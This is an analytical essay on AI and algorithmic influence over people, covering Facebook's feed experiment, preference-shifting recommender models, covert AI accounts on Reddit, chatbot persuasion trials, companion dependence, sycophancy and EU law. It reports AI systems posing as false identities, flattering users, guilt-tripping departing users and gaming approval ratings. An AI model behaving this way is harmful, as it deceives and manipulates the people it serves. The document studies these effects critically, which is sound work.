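The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. For some users, the feed left out some posts containing a positive word, and for others, some containing a negative word. Each time the feed loaded, such a post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still see the omitted posts on their friends' own pages.

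Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University published the results two years later (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Software had counted the emotional words in everything the participants posted that week. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. Relative to the variation between people, the effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

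Word counts are also a poor guide to mood. A woman whose feed has turned gloomy may hold back her holiday photos out of tact while feeling no different, and a program that looks for single words can easily miscount "not happy". The experiment showed that the feed changed what people wrote, but we can only guess that it changed their feelings too. Still, a tiny average effect can hide larger effects on a few people, such as a depressed user who lost most of her friends' good news for a week. Kramer and his colleagues argued that even their smallest effect mattered because, at Facebook's scale, it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

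### Terms of service as consent

Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted to take part. The paper stated that they had all accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, and that this constituted "informed consent for this research".

A letter to the Federal Trade Commission from the University of Maryland Carey School of Law (2014) disputed this. The policy in force during the experiment in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". Facebook added it four months later, in May, according to EPIC's *In re: Facebook*, the case file of a privacy group that also complained to the Commission. Even the new wording covered only what Facebook did with information about its users, not altering what they saw in order to study them. Neither version described an experiment or its risks, or offered a way to decline.

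The critics were right by the standard of *The Nuremberg Code*. Someone who joined Facebook in 2009 to see her niece's photographs could not have learned from the policy what the experiment was for or how long it would last, because nobody had designed it yet. Her freedom to stop also meant little, because she didn't know she was in an experiment. The terms authorized Facebook, at most, to run its feed. A better-drafted policy would not have solved the problem, because a user who agrees to every future experiment learns almost nothing about any one of them.

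Susan Fiske edited the Facebook study for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In emails collected in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), she said she understood that Cornell's ethics board had approved the study because Facebook filters feeds all the time under its user agreement, so the experiment resembled users' everyday experience. This is a fair point about risk, but it is a weak argument for consent because people who accept that Facebook will skip dull posts have not agreed that it may hide a friend's good news to see whether they become gloomier.

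Cornell's board had not reviewed the study's ethics. American rules for research on people, known as the Common Rule, normally require informed consent and approval by an institutional review board. They apply the principles of the Belmont Report, which came from the same National Commission that had studied psychosurgery. But the rules bind institutions that take federal research money, and Facebook took none. Cornell had promised to follow them in all its research on people, but its board decided that Jeffrey Hancock, the senior Cornell researcher, was not directly engaged in such research because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results. The published paper lists him and his student Jamie Guillory among those who designed the experiment.

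In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule and did not retract the paper. But he expressed concern that the company might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, defended the experiment in *Nature* with 32 co-signers. She wrote that it was not "an egregious breach of either ethics or law", and that nobody gains if companies may study users for profit but get into trouble for publishing what they find. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) points out that secret commercial experiments probably carry more risk for users and less benefit for everyone else. Such experiments were common. According to the University of Maryland Carey School of Law, a former member of Facebook's data science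 team said that the team could run almost any test "so long as it didn't annoy users", and that every user was in an experiment at some point. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* describes how the dating site OkCupid also matched people with partners it considered incompatible.

Meyer was right about the perverse incentive, but it is a reason to review the unpublished experiments too. A review board might well have approved this one. Under the Common Rule, a board can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver, and the Maryland letter accepted that Facebook should have the same option, with conditions such as telling people afterwards. A board might also have asked how users would feel about the experiment. In a survey taken that July, 57 percent of people who had heard of it said they would not want someone they cared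 about to be in it.

University boards can still decide that a study designed to change people's opinions without asking for their consent is outside their remit. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* used advertisements on Meta's platforms to do this. Meta gave the researchers only aggregate figures, and the board at the University of California, Davis, ruled that the work was not human research. Aggregate figures protect people's privacy, but an advertisement affects the people who see it even if the researchers can't identify them.

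### What a recommender gains by changing its users

Facebook's researchers set out to affect emotions, but a recommender system trained to get as many clicks as possible could change people without anyone intending it. Such a system can get more clicks by learning what users like, or by changing them so that they click more.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem of AI systems that change their users' preferences. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model for training software to make a series of choices. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function, *R(s, a, s′)*, scores each step, and the system learns to collect the highest total. The reward function never changes, so using this model means assuming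 that the user's preferences don't either.

Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions at that moment. The action can now change θ as well as *s*, and the score becomes *R*<sub>θ</sub>*(s, a, s′)*, so the same video may score well under one θ and badly under another. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The model does not specify which θ to use for scoring, so somebody has to choose one.

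Suppose a woman likes gardening videos, and a recommender chooses what she watches on two evenings. By her original taste, an evening of gardening videos is worth 6 points and an evening of angry political clips is worth 2. One evening of the clips changes her taste, after which the clips are worth 12 points and gardening only 1. The numbers are invented. The table gives the total for both evenings.

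| Whose taste counts | Gardening twice | Angry clips twice |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start of each evening | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Her original taste throughout | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Whichever taste she ends up with | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| The altered taste throughout | 1 + 1 = 2 | 12 + 12 = 24 |

A recommender that learns from clicks roughly fits the first row, because people click on what they want at the time. Changing the user's taste loses it 4 points on the first evening but gains it 6 on the second, so it scores higher than it would by giving her what she came for. Showing one evening of each scores lower than either. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which a taste can change only once and can't change back. If the changed user yields a higher average score than the original user ever could, changing her is the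 best strategy for any system that optimizes over a long enough period.

A shorter horizon would help in this example, because a system that considered only the current evening would choose gardening both times. But short-sighted systems can influence people in other ways, such as by promoting clickbait, which gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems with longer horizons.

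Counting only a user's original tastes also protects the gardener, but it would harm someone who arrived already hooked on angry clips. The system would keep serving her those clips, and would even have an incentive to win her back if she lost interest. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, although he might have come to question them.

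Counting the taste she ends up with is worse, because it lets the system do whatever leaves her most satisfied afterwards. Freeman's defenders relied on the same standard when they cited the grateful letters. Pettigrew's weighted average falls in between, and favors the angry clips once her original taste has less than 60 percent of the weight.

Suppose the system had shown her Italian lessons instead of the angry clips, and they bored her on the first evening but absorbed her by the second. All the numbers could stay the same, but many people would be glad the system chose the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story can reverse our judgment of an influence without changing the mathematics. A formula that uses only the scores therefore cannot distinguish a good education from a bad habit.

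Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every taste the user could come to have. Suppose an unsorted feed would be worth 5 points an evening to the gardener by either taste, or 10 in total. Gardening twice fails because it scores only 2 by the altered taste, and the clips fail because they score only 4 by the original taste. Mixing the two also fails, so the rule allows only the unsorted feed. This seems too strict, because it rules out gardening videos on the basis of a taste she would acquire only if the system gave it to her. Carroll and colleagues admit the rule may be overly restrictive. They compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

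### What feeds have changed in practice

The model shows that a recommender can profit by changing its users, but not that any real recommender has done so. Experiments on actual feeds have so far found modest effects or none. Researchers ran several large ones on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and published the first results in 2023. Neither showing people posts in date order nor changing how much they saw from sources on their own side measurably affected their political attitudes or how polarized they were.

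Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues suspected that those changes had been too diffuse, so in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) they targeted hostile content directly. In the summer of 2024 they recruited American users of X, formerly Twitter, who gave informed consent and installed a browser extension. Each time a participant opened the feed, a language model scored the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as divisive and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

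The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it pushed divisive posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. The study was completed by 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer divisive posts rated the opposing party about 2 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with at least three years of the usual change in American partisan feeling. That comparison makes a small shift sound dramatic, and they measured the shift the day after the week ended, so it may not have lasted.

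The changes in emotion seem to have been brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer divisive posts reported about 5 points less anger and about 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported similar increases. When the researchers asked after the experiment about emotions over the whole week, they found no significant difference.

Warmth toward the other party is an attitude, and a person can feel angry for an evening without wanting anything new, so neither of these is a change in wants. The nearest thing to evidence about wants is the participants' behavior, and the experiment had no significant effect on how often they opened X, how long they stayed or how much they shared. Divisive posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts. So it isn't clear that a recommender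 would gain much by making people more hostile. But a change in taste like the gardener's could easily take longer than a week, and researchers outside the companies can rarely run experiments for years.

The study also casts doubt on the idea that asking for consent ruins this kind of research. The participants knew they were in an experiment, yet 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. People can agree to let researchers alter their feeds for ten days without knowing exactly how, provided they understand what kind of change to expect and can remove the extension.

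### AI accounts on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to replies that change or seriously challenge their views. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these debates. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

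On April 26, 2025, the moderators of Reddit's Change My View (CMV) forum told members that researchers had posted AI-written comments there without their consent. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team listed some of the identities the AI had claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One comment gave a detailed account of being abused at 15. For some replies, a second language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history to tailor the argument. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

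Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* reports that, by the researchers' count, the AI was three to six times as successful as human commenters at earning deltas. A delta records a concession made in a public debate, and that concession may not last until the following week. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, reports that critics also asked how the team knew that the people awarding deltas were human.

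In its favor, the Reddit experiment took place where people had asked others to change their minds, and it mostly targeted beliefs and opinions, which people can go on examining. Who wrote the posts still mattered, though a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) questioned this because everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. Some of the arguments depended on who was making them. "I went through this myself" is evidence, and here it was false. Members had invited persuasion from people bound by the forum's rules, which prohibit undisclosed AI. Like the smoker whose husband doctors her tea, they could welcome a change of mind and still object to how somebody brought it about.

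The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible". A label on each comment would certainly have changed the results, but the researchers could have asked for volunteers willing to receive some AI replies over the coming months. Others have run persuasion trials with consenting participants. The moderators say they would have refused permission, and if the researchers expected that, they had a good reason to run the study somewhere else.

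The researchers cited an approval number, but what the university had approved was less clear than this suggested. An ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee considered this study exceptionally challenging and gave the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The moderators say the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

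The Zurich committee was independent of the research team, which made it in one way a better safeguard than John Doe had in Detroit, where the lead researcher set up both review committees himself. It spotted two of the main problems a year before the public did, but the team could ignore its advice.

The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project. It called the risks minimal and said the insights were too important to justify suppressing the results. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that a low-risk study exposes people only to the risks of daily life, and that an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably goes beyond them. She would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, promptly explain the study to participants and let them withdraw their data. She doubted she would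 have foreseen the false identities, though.

Many members were angry, and the announcement drew around 1,500 comments, many about trust. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer believed they were talking to people. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

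*How Far Did They Go?* suggests that rules built around individual consent miss harm to a community, and that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community. Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, whose permission researchers need before they study the pupils. Requiring the moderators' permission would have been enough to keep the AI accounts out of r/changemyview. But if the moderators had agreed, they would only have given the researchers access to the forum. They could not have consented, on behalf of a member who had been raped, to a machine telling her that it had been raped too.

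## What chatbots have been shown to change in their users, 2024 to 2026

The Zurich researchers said they could not have run their Reddit experiment openly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run at about the same time, of how well AI could change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults, all of whom had agreed to take part. It was then the largest study of its kind. Researchers now know a good deal about how chatbots change opinions, but much less about how they change wants, which few studies have measured.

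### Political opinions

Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. On average across versions of the experiment, people moved 9.4 points further toward that side than a control group did. A chat with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message the model had written.

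The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence. That instruction moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, so the Zurich team's profiling of Reddit users may have made little difference.

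When the models made more factual claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims passed a fact-check, but the rate for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 percent to 62 percent when its instructions stressed information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, gave a simpler explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, saying that a chatbot that needs a million facts will eventually "run out of good ones".

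Rand, Hause Lin and others also ran experiments on real elections. In late summer 2024, over 2,300 Americans chatted for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. In later experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved roughly 10 points toward a candidate they had liked less.

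Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing that figure with the chatbots' effect is a little unfair to advertising, since the chatbots changed people's ratings of the candidates but seldom how they planned to vote. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

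Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Their consent was therefore far better than any the Reddit users gave, but the results may not apply to people who encounter a persuasive chatbot unexpectedly.

About a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month, as did 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect in the British study. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including championship debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect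 had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Most of the change wore off, which is reassuring for anyone who has one such conversation. But someone who discusses the news with a chatbot every evening would never have those months for the effect to fade. Fading also doesn't mean that people discovered the errors. In the same project, how strongly people suspected their conversation partner of lying was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

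None of these experiments measured motivation. Support for a policy partly reflects what a person wants, but people can change their minds about a policy without changing what they want.

### Getting people to act

Two experiments measured whether talking with a chatbot changed what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

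The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions, but it gained the fewest signatures of the eight strategies. The other seven included helping people plan how they would act and getting them to imagine regretting doing nothing. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

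A man who dislikes nuclear weapons and signs a petition because a chatbot urged him to is acting on a want he already had. The chatbot affected his motivation, but the researchers observed this only once, just after the conversation, and signing a petition takes very little effort.

The championship debaters' study also measured charitable giving. Participants talked to either an AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either kind of conversation, so the AI does not seem to have made people more generous.

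### Mood as the purpose of treatment

Some people talk to a chatbot because they want it to change how they feel. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot that provides psychotherapy. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health care, reports that 210 patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety were treated for a month and that their symptoms fell. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls this the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, and adds that patients' working relationship with Therabot was comparable to one with a human therapist.

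Older chatbots, which mostly followed scripts, had produced similar but less consistent results. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and finds short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In one trial, students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks became less depressed than students who only received information, a moderate difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the two groups.

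These trials have limits that matter to patients. A month is a short time in the course of a depression. Participants know they are using a therapy chatbot, so some of their improvement may come from hoping it will help. Patients who feel understood by a chatbot also have a reason to keep using it even if the treatment isn't working.

The case for consent is still strong. Much like the smoker who wants to lose her craving, the patients wanted to be rid of their condition, and they joined a trial of a treatment for it. Depression often takes away people's interest in things, so a treatment that works probably also brings back some of their wants. A total symptom score doesn't show which wants return, or whether the patient still cares about the same things as before she became ill.

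### A month of daily conversations

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general product not designed as a treatment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied this kind of use in a four-week trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything the person liked.

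By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. These changes are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects. Every participant used it, so the researchers had no comparison group without a chatbot and could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

The comparisons between groups are more reliable, and the differences were small. After adjusting for time spent chatting, voice users ended the month a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users. People who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also less dependent, which doesn't fit the assumption that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

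The best-known finding was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the study, and socialized less. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in an analysis of over 3 million conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, so the pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. A woman whose friends have moved away may talk to ChatGPT for half an hour a day because she is lonely, and the chatbot may be easing her loneliness or making it worse.

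The MIT trial's measure of dependence captured one kind of want, since it covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), another paper on the same trial, covers a second kind, which is whether people would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues. It reports that a month of daily conversations shifted this preference toward AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal.

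Shi's team also ran shorter experiments that suggest why. Participants chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, but the researchers then assigned them to one at random. After five minutes of conversation, 70 percent of those who got an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who got a stranger. Preference for AI rose even among people who had first asked for a human, and they also found AI more supportive than they had expected.

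This could be a harmless change in belief, since many of Shi's participants may have wanted support all along and found a new place to get it. Over years, though, this preference could more deeply change what a person wants. For example, someone who stops calling her sister because the chatbot is always available may eventually stop missing the calls.

### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of motivation so far. The test uses a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate, so a gambler may feel a stronger pull toward the casino even though he enjoys it less.

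The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims to have had experiences of its own. Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version about either emotional topics or politics for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was down to 4 points. But users of the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. By the end, they were also about 6 points keener on seeking AI companionship in the future, after adjusting for how keen they had been at the start. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such difference a month later.

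Chatbot warmth lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, though this effect wore off over the weeks. Warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional health or social lives over the month.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting had changed:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

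The researchers describe the 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency, which seems too strong. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and most of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. Some people will also fall into that group by chance, whatever they are talking to. The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 among those who also talked about emotional topics.

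The question about future companionship is better evidence, because it asks directly about a want and users were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot. The answers show that a chatbot's personality can change users' stated desire for more of the same kind of company. The effect was modest, and an intention reported in a survey may not last. But wanting more of the same weakens a user's later consent to continue, as it does with an addictive drug.

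A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, while the warmest put people off. The researchers estimated that a typical commercial model released in 2025 was not far below the most effective level of warmth.

Other trials are less alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. Many enjoyable activities leave people wanting more, so researchers need a comparison like this before they can attribute that effect to AI in particular.

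Unlike a crossword, however, a chatbot can respond when someone tries to stop using it. The same paper cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. Some messages appealed to guilt, and others suggested the user was about to miss something. These tactics kept people engaged longer.

Year-long studies can't easily separate cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. It reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people helped to explain this. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. People whose lives were getting worse may also have had more reason to keep using the service.

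For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after recording why each of them used AI, such as for entertainment, company or escape from stress. Stronger motives of every kind predicted later trouble controlling their use, especially among people who turned to AI to manage their feelings. These motives may help identify who is at risk, but the study didn't test whether using AI had changed them.

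### Cravings and goals

Some chatbots are meant to help people control a craving. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes GAMBOT, a messaging program for problem gamblers. In a controlled study of about 197 people, those who used it reported less severe gambling problems than those who only filled in assessments. Rigorous trials are scarce, according to the review. A lower severity score doesn't prove that the craving faded. Users may want to gamble as much as before but have become better at resisting, which is still a good result.

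Other chatbots help people pursue goals they have chosen themselves. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) tested five such chatbots on 543 people, whose goals included running a marathon and learning a programming language. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who planned their goals with a chatbot made more progress than people who used a questionnaire, partly because they felt accountable. The final analysis included only 323 of the 517 people who entered that trial.

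Few people would object to this kind of influence, because the user picks the goal and can judge whether the chatbot is helping. But progress toward it doesn't show that she came to want the goal more. She may have wanted to run a marathon for years and needed somebody to ask about her training.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Kirk's trial is about short-term wants and intentions, and the goal-setting trials are about carrying out goals. No trial seems to have tracked whether people's identity or values change over months of chatbot use. Those changes would matter most for consent, but they are also the slowest and hardest to measure.

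### Who was right in the quarrel

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the cost of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found it in all kinds of personal advice. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The team also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the cases where readers had decided the poster was in the wrong.

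The researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that did not flatter. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the other group did, and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. In a similar experiment with 804 people and imaginary quarrels, the differences were 62 and 28 percent.

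Both groups talked to an AI, so some of the gap may come from the other model persuading people that they had been at fault. The flattery could still be harmful, but the experiment doesn't show how people would have felt if they had consulted nobody.

Willingness to apologize is in a sense a motivation, but it may have fallen simply because participants believed they had done nothing wrong. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which would encourage that belief. If that is why willingness fell, a conversation with the other person might correct the belief, but people who feel sure they were right have less reason to start one.

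Laboratory studies can't show how often chatbots change people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could leave users less able to form their own view of reality, make their own judgments or act on their own values. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on a partner or relative it knew only from the user's account, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

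Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were considerably more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and their rate rose over time. A service with ten million conversations a day could still produce thousands of severe cases daily.

The study measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. A transcript can't show what a person came to want after the conversation ended. A woman who sends her sister a message that Claude wrote may have known what she wanted to say and lacked the words, or she may have let Claude decide what she wanted to say. The transcript could look much the same in both cases.

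Users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more of this potential. Cheng's participants similarly rated the flattering model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

### Training on approval

These ratings matter because companies use people's approval to train their models. In outline, a model produces several replies, people indicate which they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely. These preferences don't show whether people liked a reply because it was good advice or because it was pleasant to read. Suppose a man asks whether he should apologize to his brother. One reply says he should and explains why, and another says he has every right to be angry. If most people in his position prefer the second reply, training will favor it, even though nobody at the company meant to discourage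 him from apologizing.

Over many conversations, a model could also get better ratings by changing the user, just as a recommender can get more clicks by changing someone's taste. A person who has come to rely on a chatbot's reassurance may rate it highly for giving more. Phang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Williams and colleagues as early evidence of "social reward hacking", in which an AI exploits social cues, such as flattery or mirroring the user, to raise its ratings. Training that rewards whatever users approve of can produce this behavior even if the model has no intention to manipulate.

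GPT-4o, the model used in the MIT trial, became the best-known example of a sycophantic chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made it too flattering, and many users protested when the company later withdrew the model.

Treating those protests as mere symptoms would be unfair. Some users had probably found real comfort in GPT-4o, and they knew their own lives better than the critics who mocked them. They could also complain loudly when they lost something, which many lobotomy patients could not. Still, the protests have the same weakness as the grateful letters to Freeman, and users who had tired of the model had no reason to protest.

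User satisfaction is good evidence that a chatbot is clear, polite and useful for the task at hand. But it can't show that the chatbot's influence was harmless if that influence also affects how satisfied users are. In the persuasion experiments, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Dissatisfaction is often more informative, since a user who says a pleasant chatbot is making her life worse has noticed a problem despite the chatbot's charm.

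Companies could learn more by asking users later and by asking about their lives outside the chat. If companies had tested Kirk's models for only a day, users would have rated the warm versions much higher. Over the month, users came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. But companies could not have learned from the ratings at any point that the warm versions were increasing demand for AI companionship without making anyone healthier.

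## Who may authorize influence by AI under current rules

A model that learns from users' approval may learn to manipulate them even if nobody at the company wanted it to. This can be illegal under the EU's AI Act, which bans some harmful manipulation whether or not anyone intended it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, mentions training on human feedback as one way a system could pick up manipulative techniques.

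American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, and they protect children far more than adults. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. The AI laws mostly forbid certain kinds of influence or require a warning, and leave companies free to do the rest, whereas psychosurgery statutes usually start by requiring the patient's consent.

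### What the EU forbids

The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, has applied since February 2, 2025. A company breaks it only if all four of these conditions hold:

- It sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The technique aims to distort someone's behavior materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
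- The result is significant harm to that person or someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

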